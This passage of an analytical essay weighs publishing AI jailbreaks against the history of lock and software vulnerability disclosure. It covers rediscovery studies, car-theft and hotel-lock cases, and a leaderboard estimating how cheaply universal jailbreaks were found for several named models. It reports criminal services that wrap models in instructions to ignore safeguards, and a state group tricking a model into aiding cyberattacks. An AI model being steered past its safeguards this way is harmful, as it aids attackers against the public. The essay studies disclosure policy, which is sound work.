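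The formula leaves out a good deal. It counts a bored teenager and a skilled criminal as equal. It omits the benefits of warning users, which matters more for locks than for jailbreaks, and of teaching other developers. It also doesn't distinguish publishing a method from publishing only a warning, which would reach as many newspaper readers but inform far fewer attackers, and so would have a lower *p*.

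### Models that nobody can repair

The comparison does not work for an open-weight model. If some copies are never repaired, *Ts* and *Tp* are both infinite, so both products are infinite and neither is smaller. A cut-off date makes both products finite. If attackers lose interest in the model after two years, exposure is 0.8 × 24 = 19.2 with publication and 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 without it. This result is of little use, however, because the number of months is the same on both sides, so only *p* and *k* matter and publication always gives the higher exposure.

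The original argument for publishing weaknesses was that it leads to repairs, but publishing cannot lead to the repair of AI models that people have downloaded. Removing a flawed model from download sites makes it harder for casual misusers to find, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, but existing copies remain.

Many attackers don't need the jailbreak because they can remove the model's safeguards, which weakens this case for silence. Accounting for this means multiplying both sides of the comparison by the extra harm an attacker can do with the jailbreak. That extra harm is close to zero for an attacker who can already remove the safeguards, so it hardly matters whether the finder publishes. Publication could even do some good by showing developers what to fix before they release their next model, while they can still decide not to release it.

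The extra harm may be much greater if the same technique works on hosted models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* describes an attack that researchers developed on two open-weight models and that also worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Before publishing a weakness in an open model, a finder therefore needs to know whether the same attack works on hosted models. If it does, the finder should treat the weakness as one in the hosted models too, which their developers can repair.

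### When a repair comes too late

Shevlane and Dafoe claim that greater potential harm magnifies the effects of disclosure, whether good or bad. The prospect of a catastrophe therefore does not always favour secrecy. If each month of exposure is a thousand times more dangerous, the harm from publishing and the harm from withholding both grow a thousandfold, and the better choice stays the same. If the developer stays silent, the danger would be a reason to publish sooner.

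The answer changes when the harm is irreversible. Under the formula, an attacker does damage every month until the repair. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need the jailbroken model for only an afternoon, and no repair can take the instructions back. The harm then depends far more on how many attackers learn of the jailbreak before the repair than on how long it stays open. In the silent-developer case, 80 per cent of attackers learn of it if it is published and 10 per cent if it is not, so publishing is much the worse choice. This assumes that attackers act quickly and that few others find the jailbreak during the six months.

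*Rapid Response* (2024) tested ways of blocking new jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. It acknowledges that relying on fast repair alone may not be enough when a single answer can directly cause substantial harm.

The danger of publication comes from people in the Goldilocks zone, who could use the model's help but could not have found the jailbreak themselves. A state weapons programme may not need a chatbot, and many people who would like to cause mass death could not follow the instructions if they had them. If very few people are in the zone, 80 per cent of them is still a small number, though one person with a weapon of this kind might be enough to cause mass death.

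Wrongly publishing a weakness is also harder to correct than wrongly keeping quiet, because a finder can publish later but cannot withdraw information already published. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that do scientific research. It draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which concerns technologies that would let people cause catastrophic destruction with widely available materials. The paper argues that open science itself becomes a vulnerability in a world with such technologies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that dual-use technology spread widely if it favours defence, but not if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe.

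These arguments concern dangerous technology, and a jailbreak is dangerous only if the model can give real help in causing harm. The arguments could also excuse any developer that ignores reports. Secrecy does not stop the informed 10 per cent from using a jailbreak, so a finder who gets no response from the developer needs another way to get it fixed. One option is to tell a government body or another organisation that can press the developer, which shortens *Ts* without raising *p*. CNAS has proposed that US agencies receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and decide what can safely be made public.

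### How fast a hosted model can change

Hosted models avoid many of these difficulties, because their developers can repair them faster than anyone could replace a lock. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves noted that a change to a website can take effect immediately, and a hosted model is similar. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer who trains away newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, so that an attacker who finds one might get only a few useful answers.

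This is a good reply to the claim that software's rules cannot work for AI at all, but it supports private reporting more than publication. If a developer fixes a jailbreak within three days of a private message, publicity can hardly speed up the repair, and exposure is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 instead of 0.08.

It also depends on whether developers can repair jailbreaks quickly, which is disputed. Google has said that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The dispute affects what a finder should do when a developer doesn't reply, since the finder can't tell from the silence whether a quick repair was possible. The third case in the table assumes that the developer could have fixed the jailbreak in three days but didn't. If the repair would take six months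 however hard the developer worked, publishing would raise exposure from 0.6 to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8.

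## How much publication helps attackers

That calculation used invented numbers, but researchers have measured some of the quantities behind it. If criminals usually know about weaknesses already, as Hobbs and Dodd claimed in 1853, different people should often find the same weakness independently, and attacks should not rise much after somebody publishes it. Researchers have checked both predictions for software, and insurers' figures on car thefts provide a test for locks. The best evidence on jailbreaks so far is a measurement of how hard they are to find.

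### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two studies of rediscovery appeared in 2017, during an American debate over whether intelligence agencies should report the software flaws they find or keep them for spying. An agency that keeps a flaw secret risks someone hostile finding it too.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 zero-days, or flaws unknown to the makers, that a private research group had held between 2002 and 2016. According to the news site CyberScoop, outsiders had found 0.87 per cent of them after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years before the public learned of it, but a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Nothing about a flaw predicted whether it would last a short or a long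 time.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected 2,679 flaws that people had reported to the makers of the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Nearly all were rated high or critical. They found that 340 of the flaws, or 12.7 per cent, had each been reported separately by two different parties. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android.

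These are corrected figures. In the first version of the paper, some of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's own testing system reporting one flaw twice, or from one person sending several reports. Herr and colleagues then checked the records by hand and cut the rates for both browsers by about three percentage points.

The two studies differ most over the first 90 days, the typical length of an embargo. RAND's rate for that period is below 1 per cent, while Herr and colleagues report 9.5 per cent for Chrome and 20.2 per cent for Android.

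Much of the difference probably comes from which flaws each study examined. The private group in RAND's study had a collection of the kind a government might use for spying, and Ablon and Bogart warned against applying their results to other kinds of flaws. The other study examined flaws in popular programs that many people were searching at once, often for a bounty and with similar tools. Several people will report an easily found flaw in such a program.

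The researchers also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as rediscovered only if it became public, so a second finder who kept quiet did not affect their rate. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of government secrecy worry most about those finders. Herr and colleagues counted a second report to the maker, but hardly anyone sends one after a patch comes out. OpenSSL sometimes issued a patch within a week, which left little time for duplicate reports.

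Software makers also keep poor records of flaws that are found more than once. In 2014 two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one. The rediscovery rates in *Taking Stock* are therefore probably too low for the programs it covers, and RAND's may be too low as well. Neither study provides much evidence about software that few people examine.

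Neither study could observe criminals or spies directly. A leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency provides a little evidence. Somebody else had already discovered and used one of the five serious flaws in the leak. Herr and colleagues mention this rate but advise scepticism, because outsiders don't know how many other flaws the agency held.

About seven in every eight flaws in the larger study had only one recorded finder, which suggests that it is usually wrong to assume someone else already knows about a particular flaw. A rediscovery rate also overstates what attackers know, because the second finder may be an honest researcher hoping for a bounty. The share of attackers who know about a typical flaw, *k* in the earlier calculation, is probably far below 12.7 per cent, though even one criminal who finds a flaw can do a great deal of damage.

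The benefit of the shorter deadlines that Google and Anthropic have announced depends partly on how soon flaws are rediscovered. For Chrome, a second person found 6.9 per cent of flaws within a month and 9.5 per cent within three months, so shortening an embargo from 90 days to 30 would have avoided only about a quarter of the rediscoveries in those three months. But the later figures are less reliable, because many flaws had been patched by then and people had stopped reporting them.

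All this describes the period before AI models began finding flaws. The duplicate reports that Linux kernel maintainers now receive suggest that rediscovery has become much more common in popular software, but they don't measure how often it happens.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of the antivirus company Symantec came closer to observing criminals. They used logs of the program files downloaded to 11 million Windows computers, whose owners had agreed to share them. They started with malicious files that antivirus software could by then recognise, each linked to a flaw that had become public, and searched the old logs for the same files. If a file had reached a computer before the flaw was disclosed, attackers had known about the flaw before the public did.

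They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that were not previously known to have been exploited before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and in one case for 30 months. For these flaws, Hobbs and Dodd were right, because dishonest people knew about them long before everyone else was warned.

But the early attackers mostly used these flaws sparingly. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the malicious files had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Most likely, a few attackers with chosen targets had kept each flaw to themselves, and disclosure brought in many others who attacked any computer they could reach.

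The figure of 100,000 is the top of a very wide range, and some of the increase may come from a change in how Bilge and Dumitras measured attacks. They counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software afterwards. Disclosure also doesn't happen at random, since people sometimes disclose a flaw because they have noticed attacks on it. Attackers may also speed up when they expect disclosure. In 2011, the file that attackers used to break into the security company RSA went to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public.

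The method also missed 24 of the 31 flaws that Symantec's analysts already knew attackers had used before disclosure in those years. The download logs covered only program files, but many attacks arrive in documents or through websites. Some attacks also hit too few computers to appear in the sample.

A more basic problem with every study of this kind is that researchers can count only the attacks somebody detected. If a spy agency used a flaw against six people and none of them noticed, the flaw looks like one that attackers didn't know about. Such studies therefore tend to understate what attackers knew before disclosure and exaggerate how much they learned from it.

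Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang avoided part of this problem by using honeypots, decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), they compared attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and published flaws with a patch. On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks. Attacks jumped and then gradually declined when a software maker revealed a flaw by releasing its patch, but a patch reduced attacks if the flaw was already public.

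This suggests that attackers learn from patches, so even the most careful disclosure helps them somewhat. But decoy computers, or honeypots, mainly attract people who attack indiscriminately. Someone with a valuable secret flaw and a particular victim in mind has no reason to attack one, so honeypots also undercount the attackers who knew about a flaw before it was disclosed.

Attackers have since become much faster. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. The average covers only the small minority of flaws that were attacked. For those flaws, Project Zero's 2026 assumption of no delay continues the trend.

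The React2Shell flaw shows how quickly attacks can follow publication. It affected a popular set of tools for building websites and let an attacker run programs on the server. In December 2025, attackers used a published exploit to target more than 50 organisations within hours, according to SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. Amazon's security staff also saw groups linked to China attempting attacks within hours of the flaw's announcement. Many attackers were trying published exploits that did not work, so they evidently had not waited for good instructions. Withholding the exploit for a flaw this valuable to attackers might have gained defenders a day or two.

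Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7, who wrote the article, nevertheless favours publishing exploits. Rapid7 has an interest in the question because it maintains Metasploit, a public collection of exploits. McKee argues that skilled attackers will write their own exploits, and that defenders can't test whether their systems would detect an exploit they don't have. AI models can now turn a published exploit into detection rules within seconds. McKee accepts that published code makes attacks more likely, because unskilled people can run code they don't understand.

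His point about skilled attackers is sound, and the 18 flaws that attackers used before disclosure support it. But an attacker who could have written an exploit in a week still benefits from having one today, when most users have not installed the patch.

### A theft method on social media

The thefts of Hyundai and Kia cars in the United States are some of the best evidence of what happens when a weakness in a physical lock becomes widely known, because owners notice car thefts and insurers count them.

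For about a decade, both companies sold many of their cheaper cars there without an immobiliser, an electronic device that stops the engine from starting unless it recognises the key. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses American insurance claims, found that immobilisers were standard on 26 per cent of the two companies' 2015 models, compared with 96 per cent of other manufacturers'. By 2021, teenagers in Milwaukee were stealing these cars in large numbers. In 2022, videos on TikTok and YouTube spread the method across the country.

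According to the institute, theft claims rose from one or two per 1,000 insured Hyundais and Kias in the first half of 2020 to about 11 in the first half of 2023. The rate for other makes changed far less, so a general rise in car theft cannot explain most of the increase.

The claim that criminals already know about weaknesses is a poor defence of publication in this case. Some professional thieves surely knew which cars lacked immobilisers, but for years few of them used that knowledge, perhaps because cheap cars were not worth stealing. The videos reached people who wanted a joyride or a video of their own, many of them teenagers who might never have stolen a car otherwise.

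Unlike Hobbs's demonstrations, the videos showed every step of a method that took hardly any skill. Burglars also used a published attack on hotel locks, but the car thefts are better evidence because insurers counted claims before and after the method spread.

The figures don't isolate the effect of the videos. Even before the best-known videos appeared, insurers' losses from thefts of these cars in Wisconsin were more than 30 times as high in 2021 as in 2019. The method was spreading locally, by word of mouth and on smaller social media accounts. Insurance claims also leave out thefts from owners without theft cover, who are probably more common among people with old, cheap cars. The videos also weren't made by researchers to warn the public. A warning that certain models had no immobiliser would have given owners a reason to buy a steering-wheel lock without teaching anyone how to start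 the engine.

In February 2023 the two companies began offering a free software update that makes the cars harder to start without the key. The institute later compared updated cars with others of the same model and year, and found 53 per cent fewer theft claims for the updated ones. Vandalism claims were 61 per cent higher, probably because thieves broke in before discovering that the method no longer worked. Owners who went to a dealer for the update may also have been more careful about where they parked, which would make the update look more effective than it was. Even if the software caused the whole reduction, halving a rate that had risen so steeply would leave it well above its old level.

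### What it costs to find a jailbreak

No one has measured rediscovery of jailbreaks as researchers have for software flaws. The nearest substitute is an estimate of how much work it takes to find a jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), written for Gleave's non-profit, FAR.AI, gives such estimates.

They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together 500 more by hand. The researchers tried the attacks on four leading models, using requests for help in five fields: cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. To count as universal, an attack had to draw detailed and relevant answers to at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in one field. This is a looser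 standard than the eight out of eight that Cunningham and colleagues required.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
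| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The two lower prices are the total spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also made a fuller estimate, which allows for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that an attack works reliably. By that estimate, a universal jailbreak cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. The $14,000 figure comes from the fuller method, so comparing it with $58 exaggerates the gap somewhat. The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions the researchers tried.

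The low prices did not extend to biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes this less clear by describing a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 that obtained harmful information in every field. An attack can get some harmful answers about biology without reaching the 75 per cent required for a universal jailbreak, but a reader could easily conclude that the model's biological safeguards had collapsed.

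The prices also leave out the work of building FAR.AI's software, which took a team of researchers, and the risk that a developer notices thousands of suspicious requests and closes the account. The automated scoring checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, not whether it was correct, so some of these jailbreaks may produce instructions that would fail. However, the scoring missed almost a quarter of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked by hand, which could make the prices too high.

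### Who could find one unaided

For Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. Someone with that much experience doesn't need a published jailbreak for this model. A complete beginner has neither the experience nor the software, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that a person could find some of the building blocks online in about fifteen minutes.

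Timm and colleagues usually had to adapt the building blocks they found, because they expected developers to have blocked prompts already circulating widely. The method behind a prompt often still worked in a new form. This suggests that publishing an exact prompt helps beginners until the developer blocks it, while publishing the method helps people with some skill for much longer. These people are in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, because they can apply an idea but would not have thought of it themselves.

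Against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, however, an experienced tester with good software found nothing in 500 attempts, so very few would-be criminals could expect to do better. If somebody published a universal jailbreak for one of these models, almost none of the people who used it could have found it themselves. Hobbs and Dodd's argument therefore becomes weaker as safeguards improve, because publication teaches criminals little only when a model is easy enough for them to jailbreak without help.

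The two models may still have had universal jailbreaks, because the test left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly adjusts an attack in response to the model's answers. These can be the most effective attacks against the strongest safeguards. Within days of the leaderboard's publication, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that somebody had found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

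The UK AI Security Institute's testing supports the same conclusion. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this testing, Davies reported that the institute's experts had jailbroken every system they tried, but that the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. Seven hours is little to a professional with a serious purpose, but it would deter many casual misusers, whom a published jailbreak helps most.

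An attacker can also choose another model. Someone whom Claude Fable 5 refuses may turn to Grok 4.5, so a published jailbreak for Claude adds only the help that the attacker couldn't get from Grok. That may be nothing for a simple request. It could be a lot for a difficult cyberattack, if Claude is the more capable model as well as the better protected, or for biology, where the random search found no model that was easy to jailbreak.

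### Criminal trade and known misuse

Criminals sell ways around AI safeguards, though the evidence is limited to scattered cases. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two services sold by criminals under the name WormGPT. It concluded that they were existing models, Grok and Mixtral, with added instructions to ignore their safeguards. Microsoft has sued a group, accusing it of using stolen customer accounts to sell access to Microsoft's AI services, along with tools for getting past the safeguards.

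In both cases the customers bought access to a model that already worked for them, so they did not have to find or even understand a jailbreak. This suggests that some criminals would rather pay than search, and they would presumably welcome a free published jailbreak. Neither case shows how many customers there were or what they did with the access. Anthropic has warned that researchers without a well-paid way to report jailbreaks might sell them on a black market, but this is a prediction, and no sales are cited.

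Reports of actual misuse are more alarming but rarely include where the method came from. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons, explosives and planning attacks, and they mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks. The training suggests that Boko Haram's members pass methods to one another, as locksmiths and students did with master keys. The methods could have originally come from a public forum, a private contact or a member's own experiments.

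Timm and colleagues list further cases in which people used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, or states used them for cyberattacks. Many such cases may not have involved a jailbreak, since models will answer many questions that seem harmless. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's model, Claude, into helping to attack about thirty organisations. This involved getting around safeguards, but Anthropic did not trace the method to anything published.

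None of these accounts links a particular published jailbreak to a particular crime. That is only weak evidence that publication does no harm, because outsiders have almost no way to find such a link. The victim of a burglary or car theft can report it, but the only trace of a successful jailbreak may be a conversation on the developer's servers. The developer could compare that conversation with published prompts but has little incentive to announce a match. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be no record for anyone else to examine.

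## Whether publication gets a flaw repaired

Publishing a flaw may help some attackers but still make people safer if it leads to a repair. The lock trade kept the master-key flaw secret for decades without repairing it, and Hobbs and Dodd would have expected publicity to do better. The later history of three other locks only partly supports that view. Publicity led two of the makers to act, one within days, but a maker can act without customers getting better locks.

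### Twelve years and ten days

In September 2004 American cyclists learned that the barrel of a ballpoint pen could open many of the U-shaped locks sold by Kryptonite, the market leader in the United States. The locks had tubular cylinders, which take a round key. A discussion began on Bikeforums.net on 12 September, and a cyclist posted a video of a lock opening in seconds. Within about a week half a million people had downloaded videos of the technique, according to BikeBiz's *What does Kryptonite Corp think about blogging*.

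Kryptonite first offered a conditional upgrade. By 20 September it was offering free upgrades to recent customers and a rebate to people whose locks were more than two years old, as CNN/Money's *Kryptonite offers rebates on locks* (2004) reported. On 22 September, ten days after the discussion began, it promised to exchange any tubular lock for free.

But the flaw had been public for 12 years. In 1992 the journalist John Stuart Clark worked with a Nottingham bicycle thief on a magazine article that described the pen method, and the BBC covered it too. A reader pointed this out in a comment on *Bike Lock Fiasco* (2004), a post on Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton University blog. The post argued that the discovery had not caused the crisis, which began when the news reached the general public.

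The 1992 magazine article had put almost no pressure on Kryptonite. It did not mention the company, and Steve Down, Kryptonite's general manager, told BikeBiz that the company's managers had not known about it. The company had also changed hands since then. The 2004 videos, by contrast, showed a named brand failing in its largest market. Kryptonite also guaranteed its locks for up to $3,500 if a customer's bicycle was stolen, so it could expect claims as well as embarrassment.

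Kryptonite was also about to launch locks with a different cylinder at a trade show, and Down said the forum posting "made us do things quicker". Publicity sped up a change that was already coming. A maker without a better design nearly ready could not have responded in ten days, even under the same publicity.

By March 2005 about 90,000 people had registered for an exchange, and Kryptonite put the cost at $10 million (Kerber, 2005, *Interview with Kryptonite's General Manager from The Boston Globe*). The company closed the programme after 15 months. Its spokeswoman wrote in a comment on BikePortland's *Answers from Kryptonite* (2006) that it had replaced more than 380,000 locks worldwide. That total includes locks from dealers and distributors, so it doesn't show what share of cyclists got a safe lock. One cyclist complained that he had applied too late, and that a thief had already opened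 his Kryptonite lock and stolen a good bicycle.

Other companies sold locks with the same kind of cylinder. Master Lock at first announced that its best locks were immune, and began a recall only in October. Down said most competitors "ducked down and got clean away". Some companies asked to buy Kryptonite's old locks and sell them in countries where people might not have heard about the pen. Kryptonite refused. The request shows that publicity gets a flaw repaired only where customers hear about it.

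### A hotel lock and a burglar

In the summer of 2012 Cody Brocious, a 24-year-old security researcher, showed that a home-made device could open Onity keycard locks. Brocious (2012) estimated that hotels had about ten million of these locks, although The Register (2012) put the number of hotel rooms at four million. He presented the flaw at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas without first warning Onity, and he put the code for the device on his website.

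A few people in the trade had known about the flaw earlier. Brocious's former employer had reportedly sold the technique to a locksmith training firm for $20,000. Police, military and intelligence agencies sent staff to the firm's classes, according to the ACLU's *Hotel Lock Security Vulnerability is Reminder of Government's Ambiguous Role*, but neither the firm nor the agencies told the public. The company that managed a Houston hotel where thefts had occurred said it learned of the flaw from a magazine article about Brocious.

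Onity first called the method "unreliable, and complex to implement", as Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers target hotel room key card security* reported. Hobbyists soon made it more reliable. Aaron Cashatt, a waiter in Arizona with a criminal record, saw a television report, found the code and instructions online, and built the device for about $50. Over the next year he robbed hotel rooms in several states. Police attributed 78 burglaries to him, according to Pocket's *Inside an Epic Hotel Room Hacking Spree*, a reprint of an article by Andy Greenberg. Cashatt himself explained the connection between the published method and his burglaries, and nobody has traced a crime to a published AI jailbreak as clearly.

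Publication did not lead to a quick repair, because Onity had no way to update the software in its locks. Each lock needed a new circuit board, at a cost of $25 or more, and Onity initially expected hotels to pay. It sent them free plastic plugs to cover the port that the device used, which stopped Cashatt until he worked out how to remove them. In December 2012, about four months after the presentation, Onity agreed to pay all or part of the replacement cost for some large chains, including Marriott and Hyatt. Todd Seiders, who managed risk for a hotel insurance firm, said the company "finally relented" under pressure.

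The number of locks Onity repaired is still disputed. Seiders thought the problem was more or less fixed, though perhaps not at small family-run hotels. Cashatt, who had been in prison for years, guaranteed that the device would still work nearly everywhere. Onity told Greenberg that it had shipped "mechanical solutions" to every affected customer it knew of, but did not say how many were new circuit boards and how many were plugs.

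In 2012 Greenberg and Brocious tested the device at three New York hotels, and it worked at only one. In 2017 Greenberg built the device again and tried it at the same three hotels. It opened none of the doors, but only the result at the hotel where it had worked before is evidence of a repair. The new device did open a door at a fourth hotel, which belonged to a cheap chain.

### A hotel lock reported in private

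In *Unsaflok*, Wouters, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a flaw in the Saflok hotel lock that let anyone with one keycard from a hotel, even an expired one, forge a pair of cards that opened every room. The flaw affected more than three million locks in 131 countries. The researchers told the lock's maker, dormakaba, in September 2022, before publishing, and held at least 13 meetings with it. The first hotels received upgrades in November 2023.

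In March 2024 the researchers publicly disclosed the flaw and roughly what it allowed, but withheld the full method. By then, hotels had updated or replaced about 36 per cent of the affected locks, which left some 1.9 million vulnerable. Each hotel had to update or replace every lock, reissue all its keycards and upgrade its front-desk software. Lifts, car parks and payment systems sometimes needed changes too. Schneier (2024), in *Security Vulnerability in Saflok's RFID-Based Keycard Locks*, guessed that many of the locks would never be fixed.

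| Lock | Wide publication | Maker's main response | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kryptonite | September 2004, with videos | Free exchange announced after ten days | More than 380,000 locks replaced by early 2006 |
| Onity | Summer 2012, with code | Help with costs for some large chains after about four months | Share repaired unknown; one of four hotels tested in 2017 still vulnerable |
| Saflok | March 2024, without the full method | Upgrades from November 2023, 14 months after the private report | About 36 per cent of locks updated by March 2024 |

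The Saflok researchers seem to have done better than Brocious. More than a third of the locks were safe from the flaw before it was published, and neither the researchers nor dormakaba, in *Security Vulnerability and Available Mitigations for Hospitality Properties*, knew of anyone using it. The case also shows that a lock-maker may start repairs before the public hears of a flaw, though dormakaba presumably expected the researchers to publish eventually and so was under some pressure.

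It is harder to tell which part of the procedure prevented burglaries. The Saflok researchers gave a long warning and also withheld the method, whereas Brocious did neither. If he had kept his code to himself, Cashatt would probably have had nothing to build, even if the maker had received no warning. The lack of burglaries after the Saflok disclosure may therefore be due to publishing less detail rather than telling the maker first.

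The locks also differed, since many Saflok locks could take new software but every Onity lock needed a new part. A forged Saflok card can also make the lock record the wrong keycard or staff member, so hotels may have missed some thefts. Much of the contrast comes from Cashatt's burglaries. Apart from those and a handful in Texas, nobody has publicly reported break-ins that used the Onity flaw.

The comparison slightly favours Brocious on speed. About four months after he published, Onity agreed to help large chains with the cost of repairs, though this does not show when the locks were repaired. The first Saflok upgrade came 14 months after the private report, but dormakaba may have needed most of that time to design it. The wait also meant that for 18 months nobody told guests at Saflok hotels that the deadbolt would not keep out someone with a forged card, and that they needed something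 like a door chain.

The upgraded locks may not be secure either. *RFID Security in Housing and Hotels*, a 2026 student project, reports that the newer Saflok systems are vulnerable too, though its short summary gives no details.

Sometimes publicity improves only the products a maker has not yet sold. In 2025 two researchers announced flaws in electronic safe locks made by Securam. Schneier (2025) reports in *Hacking Electronic Safes* that the company planned to fix its new locks by the end of the year but had no plans to fix those it had already sold. Existing owners would still have the flawed locks, and more people would know about the flaw.

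### How disclosure changes the speed of patches

Three locks are too few to show how makers usually behave, but there are far more cases in software. Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang, who worked on the honeypot study, examined these with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to compare how likely makers were to release a patch at any given moment before and after a flaw became public.

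Disclosure raised that likelihood nearly two and a half times. Suppose a maker has a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any day while the flaw is secret. The average wait is then 100 days. If disclosure raises the chance to 2.5 per cent, the average wait falls to 40 days. (These daily chances are invented to show the size of the effect.)

Makers also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source makers were faster than others. Makers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. The response apparently depends on who publishes a flaw and who learns of it. In the Kryptonite case, a magazine article had no effect, but a video watched by half a million people led to a recall.

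Disclosure may not explain the whole difference, since attacks already under way can lead a finder to publish and also push the maker to repair the flaw faster. But some finders publish because the maker has ignored them, and such a maker may be slow even after publication, which would make disclosure look less effective than it is. The records also come from the early 2000s, when makers were less used to outside reports. Still, the effect is large, and Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in a second data set.

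The threat of disclosure may be enough to get a flaw repaired. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Hao Xu used a mathematical model in which a coordinator decides how long a flaw stays secret and the software's maker then decides when to release a patch. Left to itself, the maker usually releases the patch later than would be best for society, but the coordinator can speed up the release by shortening the secret period. A longer period does not always produce a better patch. The model doesn't show how much faster real makers work under a deadline, but Project Zero's record, with over 95 per cent of flaws fixed in time, is consistent with it.

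### Released patches and installed ones

All these results concern when a patch comes out. The Slammer worm's victims had six months to install the patch, so a faster release would have done little for them. Some owners of other products have no patch to install, even after the maker has announced one.

Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, looked for such owners among people with home routers and internet cameras. They ran 54 published exploits against copies of the devices' built-in software, covering 566 models from eight makers. An exploit worked on a model in 467 cases, and in 422 of them the public disclosure had not listed that model as vulnerable. Of the models with these unlisted flaws, 181 were still vulnerable with the latest software installed. An internet scan found more than 1.04 million devices of those 181 models.

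The finder of one flaw in Netgear routers reported it in four models. Netgear agreed that one was vulnerable, denied that the other three were, and found six more vulnerable models itself. It patched one model but did not patch the six because it no longer supported them. Tay and colleagues then found the flaw in five more models that nobody had listed. At least 12 models therefore had the flaw, and the owners of 11 never received a patch.

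Disclosure left the owners of those last five models worse off, because attackers had a working exploit while an owner who checked the official list would have concluded that the router was safe. Tay and colleagues want finders and makers to check more carefully which products share a flaw, but they do not argue against disclosure.

The count may be too high, because the researchers ran the software in an emulator and not on the devices themselves, and an attacker may not be able to reach the vulnerable part of every device that a scan can see. It may also be too low, because the 54 exploits are a small sample of those available. Many of the vulnerable devices were old. People often keep a router for six to ten years, and nothing on it tells them that support has ended, as Tay points out in Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers*.

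### What counts as repairing a jailbreak

Uninstalled repairs are largely not a problem for hosted models, because releasing a repair also installs it. It is harder to tell whether a jailbreak has been repaired than whether a lock has. A lock cylinder that a pen can no longer turn is clearly better, but a safeguard blocks only some jailbreak attempts, and the share it blocks depends on who is trying and what they are attempting.

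After a government order took Fable 5 out of service in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique and restored the model in less than three weeks. The company found that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too limited to help an attacker.

If those remaining answers were useful, a 1 per cent failure rate would matter. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, though the developer might notice the attempts and close the account. The figure also covers only one technique. Timm and colleagues found that the method behind a blocked prompt often worked again in a different form, so a developer that blocks 99 per cent of attempts using one technique may block a much smaller share of attempts using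 similar ones.

Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags, but even a small increase can affect many people because harmless requests greatly outnumber attacks. If one coding request in 10,000 were an attack, and the new classifier wrongly stopped one extra harmless request in every 1,000, it would stop about ten extra harmless requests for every attack.

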